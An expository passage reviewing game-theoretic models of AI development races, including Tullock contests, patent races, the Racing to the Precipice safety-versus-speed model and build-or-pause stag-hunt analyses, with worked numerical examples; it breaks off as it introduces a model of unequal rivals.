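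In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each firm makes one investment, which gives it a fixed chance per month of making a discovery. The first to succeed takes the prize. Suppose firm A has a 2 percent chance each month and firm B has a 1 percent chance. Then A will come first about two-thirds of the time, because it supplies two-thirds of the combined rate. If a firm's monthly chance is proportional to its effort, this is the same rule as in Tullock's contest with r = 1. Baye and Hoppe (2003) make this connection in *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games*.

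If B doubles its monthly chance to 2 percent, the average wait for the discovery falls from about 33 months to 25, which may benefit everyone. B's chance of coming first also rises from a third to a half, entirely at A's expense. This transfer is business stealing, the part of a contestant's gain that comes from rivals and adds nothing to the total. B counts it as a gain, so it invests more than would be best for the two firms together. Loury finds that when more firms compete, each spends less but the discovery comes sooner, and that too many firms enter.

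B's past work doesn't help it in this model, so if neither firm has made the discovery after a year, both are back where they started. Fudenberg and colleagues object that this is hardly a race, since neither firm can take the lead. In their model, a firm's chance of success grows with its accumulated experience. They assume the prize is large enough to be profitable for a firm working alone, but not for two firms that both keep going until the end.

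Now suppose firm A starts one day before firm B. If both continue, A will always have one more day of experience, so it will first reach the point where staying in is worthwhile even against a competitor. At that point B still expects a loss and knows A won't leave, so B drops out. But B can foresee this at the start, so it never enters. A one-day head start therefore leaves A without a competitor, even though B would have had almost as good a chance of making the discovery if it had competed. Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption, where ε stands for an arbitrarily small number.

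Preemption requires that the follower cannot overtake the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues describe two ways the follower might do so. If the research has stages, a follower may get lucky in the first stage and begin the second before the leader. Or if firms learn about each other's progress only after a delay, a follower can work hard in secret and catch up before the leader responds. In both cases firms compete fiercely when nearly level, but a firm that falls too far behind gives up. As the delay shrinks towards zero, the outcome returns to ε-preemption. In this model, secrecy therefore keeps a race going that good information about rivals could end early.

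The assumed size of the prize matters just as much. If the prize is so valuable that both firms would expect a profit even from racing to the end, neither has a reason to drop out, however far behind it starts. People who think advanced AI is worth trillions of dollars, or control of the world, should therefore not expect laggards to give up easily.

Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, and Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found less extreme behaviour in races with random progress. The leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder when the gap closes, because a small step forward can then change who is the favourite. When the gap is wide, the follower gains little from the same step and the leader hardly needs it.

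Laboratory evidence for this is mixed. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) found that average effort was highest when the players were tied. But *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, an earlier test of Harris and Vickers' model, found only limited support for it. Leaders didn't invest more than followers who were moderately behind, and the races didn't turn into monopolies as the gap widened.

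### A contest model of the race for AGI

The economists Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri (2020) applied contest theory directly to AGI. In their model, two teams compete for a prize worth 1. If team 1 invests x and team 2 invests y, team 1's chance of winning is

a × x ÷ (b + x + y).

Here a is the highest chance of success that team 1's technology could give it, and b reflects how hard the research is, which makes it possible that nobody succeeds. Each unit of investment costs c. Whereas Tullock's contestants maximise profit, these teams maximise their chance of winning and stop investing only when they would otherwise expect to lose money.

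Team 1 breaks even when b + x + y = a/c. It therefore invests until the two teams' total investment reaches a/c − b, which Naudé and Dimitri call its competition coefficient. Suppose that for team 1, a is 0.5, b is 10 and c is 0.01, which gives a coefficient of 40. Team 2 is the same except that its a is 0.48, so its coefficient is 38. If team 1 invests 40, it has a 40 percent chance of the prize and exactly covers its costs. Team 2 would then lose money on any investment, so its small disadvantage is enough to keep it out.

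Naudé and Dimitri conclude that only the most competitive teams will take part, and that the number of teams racing for AGI is unlikely to be very large. They find this reassuring because earlier work had suggested that the danger grows with the number of teams. Two changes to the model alter the result. If the stronger team maximises profit instead of its chance of winning, it invests less, and the weaker team may find it worth entering. If there is a second prize for a useful but not dominant AI, the teams invest more than in a pure winner-take-all race.

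They recommend that governments tax AGI, with higher rates for less friendly AGI, and use public contracts to steer research. They also recommend that governments offer second prizes, which seems to conflict with their own analysis, in which a second prize makes the dominant AGI more likely to appear.

The prediction that there would be few teams has held up reasonably well, but the model's stronger result, that several teams compete only if their coefficients are exactly equal, has not. Exact equality is very unlikely, yet Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all develop advanced models, and all were among the companies that signed a White House accord on AI safety in September 2026. The teams may not know who is strongest, or their investors may tolerate losses for longer than the model allows. They may also expect several prizes instead of one, in which case the winner-take-all version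 of the model is the wrong one to use.

### How a contest differs from the emissions game

Two contestants can face a prisoner's dilemma just as emitters do. Take Tullock's contest with r = 1 and a prize of 100, and suppose that each side can spend either 9 or the equilibrium amount of 25:

| | Other spends 9 | Other spends 25 |
|---|---|---|
| **You spend 9** | 41, 41 | 17.5, 48.5 |
| **You spend 25** | 48.5, 17.5 | 25, 25 |

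Spending 25 is better for you than spending 9 whatever the other side does, although you would both be better off if you both spent 9. The gain from defecting has a different source than in the emissions game. A country that emits one more unit gets real power and industry out of it, and spreads the damage over everyone. In the contest, the prize is the same size however hard people try. When both sides spend 25, one more unit of effort raises your expected winnings by 1 and lowers your rival's by 1, so the gain is all business stealing and the effort itself is wasted.

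The ideal outcomes therefore differ too. Ten countries in the emissions game do best by emitting 5 units each, because some emissions are worth the damage. Contestants for a fixed prize do best as a group by spending almost nothing and drawing lots. AI research also produces useful systems, so it is not wasted the way spending on a fixed prize is. Only the part of a lab's effort that moves it ahead of its rivals is business stealing.

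Rivals also respond differently to restraint. In the emissions game, when one country cuts its emissions, the other nine either ignore the cut or emit slightly more. In the contest with a prize of 100, the best reply to a rival that spends y is to spend 10√y − y. That is 16 if the rival spends 4, 25 if it spends 25, 16 again if it spends 64, and nothing if it spends 100. The best reply rises and then falls because a rival that barely tries takes little effort to beat, while one that will spend almost anything isn't worth competing against. At the equilibrium, where both spend 25, a small change by one side barely affects the other's best reply. If one cuts its spending from 25 to 16, the other's best reply falls only to 24.

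The economist Li Gan reaches a similarly weak result for AI labs. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models labs that compete for a commercial prize and share a risk of catastrophe. When one of several equally advanced labs slows down slightly, the others also slow down if the prize is large compared with what every surviving lab keeps whether or not it wins, and speed up if the prize is small. The others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each surviving lab keeps when there are three labs, or more than eight times when there are four.

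In a race with a leader and a follower, the effect of slowing down depends on who does it. Harris and Vickers' result implies that if the leader slows down, the follower gets closer and both try harder, whereas if the follower slows down, the leader relaxes. So restraint by the leading lab, the one people most often ask to slow down, could intensify the race unless the same rule binds the others.

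It is less clear that a lone racer does more harm than a lone emitter. The comparison of AI with Pettit's foul dealer assumed that developers who pause end up worse off than if nobody had paused. In a Tullock contest with r = 1, this need not happen. Suppose that nine of ten contestants halve their effort from 9 to 4.5, while the tenth continues to spend 9. The nine now expect about 4.6 each, compared with 1 when everyone raced. Even if the tenth raises its spending to 23, its best response, they still expect about 2.6 each. The tenth is free-riding on their restraint, much like a lone emitter who benefits from others' cuts.

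If the biggest spender always wins, however, the nine lose their 4.5 each and get nothing, whereas racing would have left them at zero on average. The losses become much larger if the winner can then harm or dominate the losers, but that is an extra assumption about what the winner would do, not part of the definition of a winner-take-all prize.

Decisiveness also determines whether a small lead brings a jump in payoff. An emitter loses little by modest restraint. The same is true in the raffle-like contest, where spending 24 instead of 25 lowers a contestant's expected payoff by only about 0.02, even though the winner takes everything. But if the biggest spender always wins and your rival has spent 50, spending 51 leaves you 49 ahead, while spending 49 leaves you 49 behind.

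The argument for an AI race depends on the contest being closer to the second of these than to a raffle. Gan measures a contest's decisiveness by how much each month of head start improves a lab's odds. In his main example, a lab that finishes a year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent in a three-way tie. He chose this figure to make the labs in the model race at an assumed speed, so it is not an estimate from data. If it were right, a lab's chance would fall from 33 percent to just under 32 if it arrived one month after two level rivals. If the first to arrive always won, the same delay would reduce its chance to zero.

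## The race-to-the-precipice model step by step

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race in which the team in front always wins, however small its lead. It was a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and a journal version followed in 2016. Each team decides how careful to be and can get ahead by taking fewer precautions, whereas Tullock's contestants decide how much to spend.

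The race has n teams. Each has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0, for no precautions, and 1, for total safety. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. For example, a team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.5 scores 0.3. It loses to a team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.4, and the winner's AI has an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster.

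A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much worse a rival's success is for the team than its own. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The size of µ determines how much a team can improve its chance of winning by skipping precautions. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to its score. If µ is 10, the teams' capabilities usually differ by more than that, so recklessness rarely changes who wins. If µ is 0.1, the winner depends almost entirely on the teams' safety levels.

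### How much safety the teams give up

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought AI researchers of the time were in a similar position, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

The teams are then in identical positions, so in equilibrium they all choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, because the AI works with probability s either way and the team prefers its own success by e. So it gains εse/µ. But if it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε × 1/n. It has no reason to change its safety level when the two are equal, which gives

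s = µ/(en), or 1 if that is more than 1.

When there are two teams and µ and e are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 percent. If e is 0.5 instead, both teams choose total safety and there is no risk.

In the second scenario, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. Take two teams with µ = 1, and suppose that both set their safety to some fraction k of their capability. A team with capability x wins with probability x, so lowering its safety by ε costs it εx. In return, it can now beat rivals whose capability is up to ε/(1 − k) above its own, and each such win is worth kx × e. The gain and the cost are equal when k = 1/(1 + e). For n teams the equilibrium is

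s = x/(en − e + 1), or 1 if that is more than 1.

At e = 1, a team with capability 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.45 and a team with capability 0.2 chooses 0.1. Weak teams are more reckless because they seldom win, so they seldom suffer from the risk they add. The stronger of two teams, whose capability averages 2/3, still wins. Its safety level averages 1/3, so the risk is 67 percent.

In the last scenario, everyone knows everyone's capability. Suppose the leader has 0.7 and the follower 0.5, a gap of 0.2, and e is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the follower could win by choosing just under 0.4. It would then succeed almost 40 percent of the time, which is better than the 0.3 it gets from letting the leader win (half of 0.6). So the leader has to cut its own safety to 0.4. The follower could now win only by going below 0.2, and it already gets 0.2 by losing. In general,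 if the gap between the top two teams is Δ, the leader's safety level is

s = Δ/e, or 1 if that is more than 1.

Here are the risks of disaster with two teams and µ = 1:

| | e = 1 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No team knows any capability** | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| **Each team knows its own** | 67% | 56% | 39% |
| **Every team knows all of them** | 67% | 42% | 10% |

For other values, the general formulas for the risk are:

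| | When µ is small | When µ is larger |
|---|---|---|
| **No team knows any capability** | 1 − µ/(en), if µ < en | 0 |
| **Each team knows its own** | 1 − µn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)), if µ < en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
| **Every team knows all of them** | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)), if µ < e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) |

In all three scenarios the most capable team wins, as it would have if every team had taken full precautions. The teams run a large risk of disaster without changing which one wins, much as Tullock's contestants waste effort competing for a prize of fixed size.

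Armstrong and colleagues put most emphasis on the finding that knowledge can increase risk. In their model, risk is always lowest when teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own, but whether it is higher when they know everyone's or only their own depends on the parameters. At e = 0.5 in the first table, teams that know all capabilities run less risk than teams that know only their own. At e = 1 and µ = 4, the risk is 23 percent if they know all capabilities and 8 percent if they know only their own. When capabilities are private, a reckless winner is likely only if all the teams are weak, whereas when they are public, it is enough for the top two teams to be close in capability. In the patent races of Fudenberg and colleagues, a follower that could see it was behind dropped out, which relieved the pressure on the leader. Here the follower can always threaten to overtake by taking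 more risk.

Adding teams usually raises the risk. With µ = 1 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises it from 0 to 60 percent when no team knows any team's capability, from 56 to 72 percent when each knows only its own, and from 42 to 67 percent when capabilities are public. When no capabilities are known, the risk rises because the gain from cutting safety, εse/µ, doesn't depend on the number of teams, while the expected loss, ε/n, shrinks as teams are added, since a team counts the danger of its own AI only if it wins. The exception is when capabilities are private and µ is high. With µ = 6 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 2.1 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five, because five teams are unlikely all to be weak.

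Armstrong and his co-authors recommend building trust, sharing technology and merging teams into joint projects, which would reduce both enmity and the number of competitors.

### Enmity as the size of the prize

The size of the prize, e, is what a team gains by winning compared with watching a rival succeed. When e is zero, a better chance of winning is worth nothing, so no team has a reason to give up any safety for it, and full safety by every team is an equilibrium whatever the teams know. A promise by the winner to share its profits would work by lowering e. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the model to study such a promise.

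When capabilities are private, however, a very small prize is much more dangerous than no prize. As e shrinks towards zero, the risk for two teams with µ = 1 falls only to 33 percent. A team with almost no capability hardly ever wins, so the slightest rivalry makes it abandon its precautions. A slightly stronger team then has to give up some safety too, because losing to the reckless team would be worse, even if it cares little about who wins. The same reasoning applies to each stronger team in turn. Most of the risk therefore comes from fear of another team's careless AI rather than from wanting the prize.

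Enmity, e, compares the gap between winning and losing with the gap between winning and a disaster. Suppose that winning is worth 1 to a government, losing is worth 0 and a disaster is worth −9. Adding 9 to each number and dividing by 10 changes none of the government's decisions, and puts the values on the model's scale, where success is 1 and a disaster is 0. Losing is then worth 0.9, so e is 0.1, although the prize is winner-take-all. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, add a separate cost of catastrophe to their own model, in which states can also pause. They give as a reason that the 0-to-1 scale seems to prevent a disaster from being much worse than losing, but e already accounts for that difference. If the winner takes everything and a disaster would be far worse than losing, the right-hand column of the first table applies, not the left.

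The only downside of safety for these teams is a lower chance of winning. They can't save money by leaving precautions to others, so the model includes a race but no free-riding on the cost of safety.

A small change adds free-riding to the model. Suppose there are five teams, e = 0, and each unit of safety lowers a team's payoff by 0.3. If everyone starts at total safety and one team cuts its level by 0.01, it gains 0.003. Its AI gets built a fifth of the time, so the cut lowers every team's expected payoff by 0.002, including its own. The team comes out 0.001 ahead, while the other four lose 0.008 between them. No team in this version wants to beat the others, but each skimps on safety for the same reason that countries emit too much.

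Even without such a cost, a careless winner can harm its rivals, because they would have shared in its success. Each unit of safety the winner gives up lowers every rival's expected payoff by 1 − e. This hazard externality is largest at e = 0, but winning then brings no extra payoff, so teams have no incentive to cut safety. At e = 1 that incentive is strongest, but the externality disappears because the losers get nothing whether or not the winner's AI works. A disaster would also harm everyone outside the race, but the model does not include their payoffs.

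### Nobody can stop, and only one team finishes

Fudenberg and Koh call the model static because each team decides only once. No team can see a rival cutting corners and respond, or promise to stay careful as long as the others do.

No team can stop the race, because some team always builds the AI. If every team chooses total safety, the strongest one is certain to build a safe AI. Safety in the model therefore depends on whether teams are willing to choose it, but in practice, developers who want to be safe may not yet know how and may need time to find out. The model also has no payoff for a world without advanced AI. This is a more serious omission than the apparent limit on how bad a disaster can be, because a government deciding whether to pause would want to compare a disaster with the world as it is, not just with losing the race.

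The assumption of a single winner affects the model's results on the number of teams. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), every developer ends up with a competing product, and the most reckless developer sets the risk for all. The prize then goes to one of them by Tullock's rule, with stronger and less restricted products more likely to win. The danger arises with two competitors, and adding more reduces it, because with more rivals a small step towards recklessness is less likely to change who wins but raises the risk of disaster just as much. In the 2013 model, the extra risk counts only if the reckless team wins, so each team gives it less weight as the number of teams grows.

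By Polborn's formula, a race is most dangerous with two rivals if the value of the prize is no greater than the harm a disaster would do to a loser. If the prize is worth more than that, three rivals can be more reckless than two.

Polborn also finds that if the contest is decisive enough, everyone abandons all restraint, even when the prize is tiny compared with the disaster. The same happens in the 2013 model when µ is close to zero, because even slight carelessness is then enough to win.

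### Races with many rounds

In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), the teams race over many rounds and see what their rivals do. In each round a team plays safe or unsafe. Safe play slightly reduces a team's payoff. Unsafe play is v times as fast, but a team that always plays unsafe has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains. In the main version, only the unsafe team suffers this setback. The teams belong to a population of 100 in which strategies that earn more are copied more often, rather than each team working out its best strategy as in a Nash equilibrium.

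Han and his co-authors distinguish short races from long ones. In their short race, the final prize is 10,000 and takes 100 rounds to reach at safe speed, so it is worth 100 per round. Income along the way is only 4 per round and safety costs 1, so we can ignore both. Suppose an unsafe team moves v = 1.5 times as fast as a safe one and loses everything with probability p = 0.5. Two safe teams split the prize and get 50 each per round. An unsafe team facing a safe one reaches the whole prize in two-thirds as many rounds, which would be worth 150 per round, but the risk of losing everything halves its expected payoff to 75. Two unsafe teams expect 37.5 each.

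| | Other plays safe | Other plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **You play safe** | 50, 50 | 0, 75 |
| **You play unsafe** | 75, 0 | 37.5, 37.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. In general, two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones if p is more than 1 − 1/v, which is 33 percent here. But safe play spreads through the population only if p is more than 1 − 1/(3v), or 78 percent. Above that threshold, playing safe is the better choice against an opponent equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Between 33 and 78 percent, the teams race although they would all be better off if none did. From 67 percent upwards the game is a stag hunt, because a team no longer gains by playing unsafe against a safe opponent, but up to 78 percent the teams still play unsafe for fear that their opponent will.

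Below a risk of 33 percent, Han and colleagues conclude that regulation would do harm, because the teams gain more from speed than they lose from setbacks. But they measure social welfare by the teams' average payoff. If a setback also hurt the public, regulation would be justified at a lower risk.

Teams in the model can retaliate by starting safe and then copying their opponent's last move. This doesn't change the result in the short race, because an unsafe team can take the prize with the lead it gains in the first round. In a race of a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 a round, less than the income teams earn along the way, so safe play and copying largely displace unsafe play. Where the risk of a setback is low in this long race, Han and colleagues think regulators should encourage more risk-taking. With more than two teams, regulation would help over a wider range of risks,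 because it is more likely that at least one team plays unsafe and wins.

The upper limit of 78 percent rests on the questionable assumption that if the unsafe team has a setback, its careful rival still gets nothing from the prize. This makes sense if the setback destroys the prize for everyone, but not if it ruins only the team that caused it. If the careful team went on to win instead, it would expect 50 against an unsafe rival when p = 0.5, more than the 37.5 it would get by being unsafe too. The prisoner's dilemma would become a game of Chicken, and the upper limit would fall to about 54 percent.

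Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, put the same game on networks in which a few teams compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Unsafe play became much less common on these networks, but hardly changed on a regular grid, where every team had the same number of neighbours.

Apart from the small payoff penalty for playing safe, Han's game is a race without a commons. When each player bears only its own setbacks, nobody benefits from anyone else's caution, so nobody can free-ride on it.

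### Luck, secrecy and the loser's mistakes

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps the 2013 model's payoffs for two states but lets luck affect who wins. The parameter m measures how decisive a higher score is, as r does for effort in Tullock's contest. When m is infinite, the higher score always wins, as in the original model. At m = 6, a state that scores 0.1 more than its rival wins about 65 percent of the time.

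More decisive races are usually more dangerous, and ignorance of all capabilities is still at least as safe as private knowledge. But public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. If two states can see that they are nearly level and the better performer is sure to win, each has a strong reason to cut corners on safety. If luck plays a larger part, cutting corners improves a state's chance of winning much less. In an example that Emery-Xu and his co-authors plot, with µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public knowledge becomes safer than private knowledge when m falls below 6. Even if the race in that example is perfectly decisive, secrecy makes very little difference, since the 2013 formulas then put the risk at about 49.5 percent in both conditions. So the original warning about sharing information is hard to apply to AI without knowing how decisive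 the race is.

"Racing to the Precipice" illustrates the danger of private knowledge with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States quickly built up its own force. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. The example fits the idea that a state may take more risk when it thinks it is behind, though it concerns how many weapons a country built rather than how carefully it built them.

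Emery-Xu and colleagues then drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. A state may run dangerous tests and still lose the race, so they let the loser's safety level count for up to half of the total. For two states that don't know their capabilities, with µ = 1 and e = 1, the risk is 50 percent if only the winner's precautions matter. If both states' precautions count equally, each chooses a safety level of 0.25 and the risk is 75 percent. At e = 0.5, the same change raises the risk from 0 to 25 percent. The risk rises because each state now controls only half of the safety of its own success, and its caution would also protect a rival's success, which it doesn't value. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a public-good effect, and it adds a form of free-riding to what was purely a race.

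### More firms and less safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) give each firm a limited stock of resources to divide between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI's arrival. They find that splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts some resources from safety to speed, which makes the race both faster and more dangerous. This agrees with most cases of the 2013 model but conflicts with Polborn's 2025 paper, in which the most reckless developer set the risk for everyone. The effect of breaking up large AI firms on safety may therefore depend on whether the main danger comes from the first AGI or from the most careless product on the market.

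Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner on average, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Wioletta Dziuda work, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because developers can then put more into both speed and safety. Limits on computing power could therefore make a concentrated industry less safe.

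When the number of firms exceeds a critical value, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. This can't happen in the 2013 model, where no payoff is below zero. To see how it can happen, suppose that five firms race for a prize of 100, that a catastrophe would cost each of them 200, and that its probability is 40 percent whether four firms race or five. A firm that races expects 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 200, or −68. If it drops out while the others continue, it gives up its chance of the prize but bears the same risk, so it expects −80. It therefore stays in for a chance at the prize, although all five would prefer that nobody raced.

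UChicago Harris reports that, according to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, if one firm can credibly commit to moving more slowly and safely, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. But in Gan's model, labs respond this way only if the prize is large enough.

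## What a shared catastrophe does to the race

In the race-to-the-precipice model, some team always builds the AI, and the teams choose only how carefully to build it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* also lets the players choose not to build it. That is closer to the choice supporters of a pause have in mind, and adding that option can turn the race into a different game.

### The option not to build

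Two players each decide whether to build a powerful AI. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first. The first AI to arrive causes a catastrophe with probability q. Compared with a world in which nobody builds one, a player gains W by winning and loses W if the rival's AI arrives first and works. Each player loses D if there is a catastrophe.

If the other player builds, you should build too, unless catastrophe is certain. The risk is q either way, and building at least gives you an even chance of winning. If the other player holds back, you get 0 by holding back as well and (1 − q)W − qD by building alone. Building alone therefore pays only when

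q < W/(W + D).

Below this threshold the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above it, the game is a stag hunt, because each player prefers to hold back as long as the other does.

For example, let W be 10 and D be 90, so that a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. The threshold is then 10 percent. Your expected payoffs on either side of it are:

| | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither builds** | 0 | 0 |
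| **Only you build** | 5 | −10 |
| **Both build** | −4.5 | −18 |
| **Only the other builds** | −14 | −26 |

At 5 percent, you gain 5 by breaking a mutual pause. At 20 percent, you lose 10, so you have no reason to break it if you trust the other player to keep it. But if both of you are already building, neither wants to stop alone.

The threshold probability of catastrophe is 50 percent if the catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The post uses this to argue against Hunter Ash's claim that deterrence can't work unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%".

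The post credits the researcher Katja Grace with making the point earlier. In AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Grace starts with an arms race in which each player who builds loses 1, and a player who builds alone takes 10 from the other. Grace then adds a 50 percent chance that building destroys everything, in which case each player loses 10. The expected payoff is now −1 for building alone, −6 each if both build, and −10 for holding back while the other builds. Each player's best choice is to copy the other. With these payoffs, the game is an ordinary arms race when the risk is below 45 percent, and above 90 percent neither player should build, whatever the other does.

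We can't tell from watching AI developers race whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, since both sides building is an equilibrium in either game. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares developers to cities that hurry to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers, and pulling them in isn't a good idea just because every city is doing it.

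### The cost of losing and the need for trust

The harm from losing the race doesn't affect the threshold W/(W + D), though people who defend racing usually stress how terrible losing would be. A player tempted to break a mutual pause compares building alone with nobody building, and it doesn't lose to a rival in either case. If the harm from losing were 50 in the example instead of 10, the threshold would still be 10 percent.

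The players do need more trust when losing is worse. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent and the harm from losing is 10, a player should hold back if they think the other player is at least 44 percent likely to do the same. If the harm is 50, they need to be 71 percent sure. They need less trust when the risk of catastrophe is higher. If the harm from losing is 10, a player needs to be 90 percent sure of the other when the risk is 11 percent, just above the threshold, but only 11 percent sure when the risk is 50 percent.

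Ash's main worry was that a rival might build in secret. That could prevent a pause even in a stag hunt. In an example from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), the United States thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it will lose control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It regards Chinese dominance as no better than losing control. A government that cares above all about its own survival then builds, because 10 percent is less than 20.

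Katzke and Futerman nevertheless think that states could trust each other enough to hold back. They call the situation a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, and illustrate it with payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint, 2 for building alone, 1 each for a race and 0 for holding back alone. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 percent likely to do so, so inspections could be far from perfect. This result depends on the assumption that mutual restraint is ten times as good as a race. If mutual restraint were only slightly better than building alone, inspections would have to be nearly perfect.

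Inspections can also reveal too much. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring thorough enough to catch cheats often exposes military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect this problem to rule out treaties covering AI in general, since armies and civilians use much the same systems. They are more hopeful about a ban on superintelligence alone, because building it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. They concede that such a project would be harder to detect if developers learned to spread the training over many sites or to train with much less computing power.

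The cost of losing drops out of the threshold only if mutual restraint means that nobody builds. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, the RAND model, assume instead that one of two countries is certain to develop AGI. Each country chooses between a normal and an accelerated programme. The winner gets A, the loser gets B, and both pay a cost c if either accelerates. A country that keeps to the normal programme while its rival accelerates has a probability x of coming first, which is less than a half. Breaking an agreement not to accelerate pays if

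(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, the left side is 20, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma when c is below 20 and a stag hunt when c is above 20. Here a country can lose even if both hold back. The worse losing is, the more a country gains by improving its odds of winning, and the higher the shared risk has to be before an agreement can hold.

Some researchers still use the prisoner's dilemma. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, begins with one in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, even though cooperation would bring the fastest economic growth.

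### One side's restraint buys no safety

Unlike a country's cut in the emissions game, which always did some good, one player's restraint in the build-or-not game does none as long as the other builds. If you stop alone when the risk is 20 percent, the risk stays the same and you lose 8 to the other player. Your expected payoff falls from −18 to −26, while theirs rises from −18 to −10.

A developer that keeps building during a rival's pause therefore gains only through business stealing. It is not free-riding on the rival's caution, because that caution has made nobody safer. Like Pettit's foul dealer, it also leaves the rival worse off than if neither had paused.

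All of this assumes that only the first AI matters, because, according to the post, the first superintelligence could defeat any later one or prevent anyone from building it. Suppose instead that each player's AI has its own 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If both build, the risk is 36 percent and each expects −32.4. A player who stops alone still expects −26, so each should hold back whatever the other does. With these payoffs, the game is a stag hunt only if the risk from each AI is between 10 and about 11 percent. Above that, the players don't need to trust each other. The post's author acknowledges in a comment that the game changes in this way if a loser's AI can also cause a catastrophe.

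One side's caution can also help if it produces safety research that the other side can use. Grace built a spreadsheet model to test this. In one case, your rival puts everything into speed, a careless AGI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and your safety work is half as useful to your rival as it is to you. You do best by putting all your effort into safety, even though this leaves you no chance of winning, because winning carelessly would be worse for you than your rival winning more safely.

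### How much winning is worth

The argument that the race is a stag hunt depends on the assumption that a catastrophe is much worse than winning is good. One commenter on the post objected that the benefit of winning could outweigh the harm of a catastrophe. A catastrophe kills everyone, but the winner might shape the whole future of the universe according to its values. Fast progress might also let the people making the decision live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. If winning is twice as good as a catastrophe is bad, the threshold is 67 percent. The post's author replied that few government officials think about life extension, but granted that the heads of AI labs might.

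A company could have a high threshold without such grand hopes. If it counts only its own profits, the most it can lose in a catastrophe is the value of its business. If it also expects winning to make it eleven times as valuable, it stands to gain ten times what it could lose, so it would build alone at any risk below 91 percent. The stag hunt is therefore more plausible for governments, which have whole populations to lose, than for firms.

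Katzke and Futerman have a good reply on behalf of governments. Supporters of racing usually assume that a superintelligence could overpower any country's armed forces. If so, it could also overpower the country that built it and lost control of it. Anyone who believes the prize is enormous should therefore also believe that losing control would do enormous harm. Katzke and Futerman add that a rival might start a war to stop the project, and that the few people in charge of a superintelligence could seize power at home. Both dangers make racing less attractive even if the AI obeys its makers.

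For a pause to hold, the players also have to believe that the risk is high enough. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have given probabilities of doom of 10 percent or more, according to the post, which would put them at or above the threshold in the worked example. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that the probability is "not zero". Grace reported in Time in 2023 that nearly half of more than 550 AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, which means that a small majority did not. In the example, one player who puts the risk at 2 percent would break the pause, and the other player, knowing this, would build too.

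### Unequal rivals and four strategic worlds

Roussel and colleagues model two states that may differ in strength, a frontrunner and a laggard. The states' choices depend on four variables:

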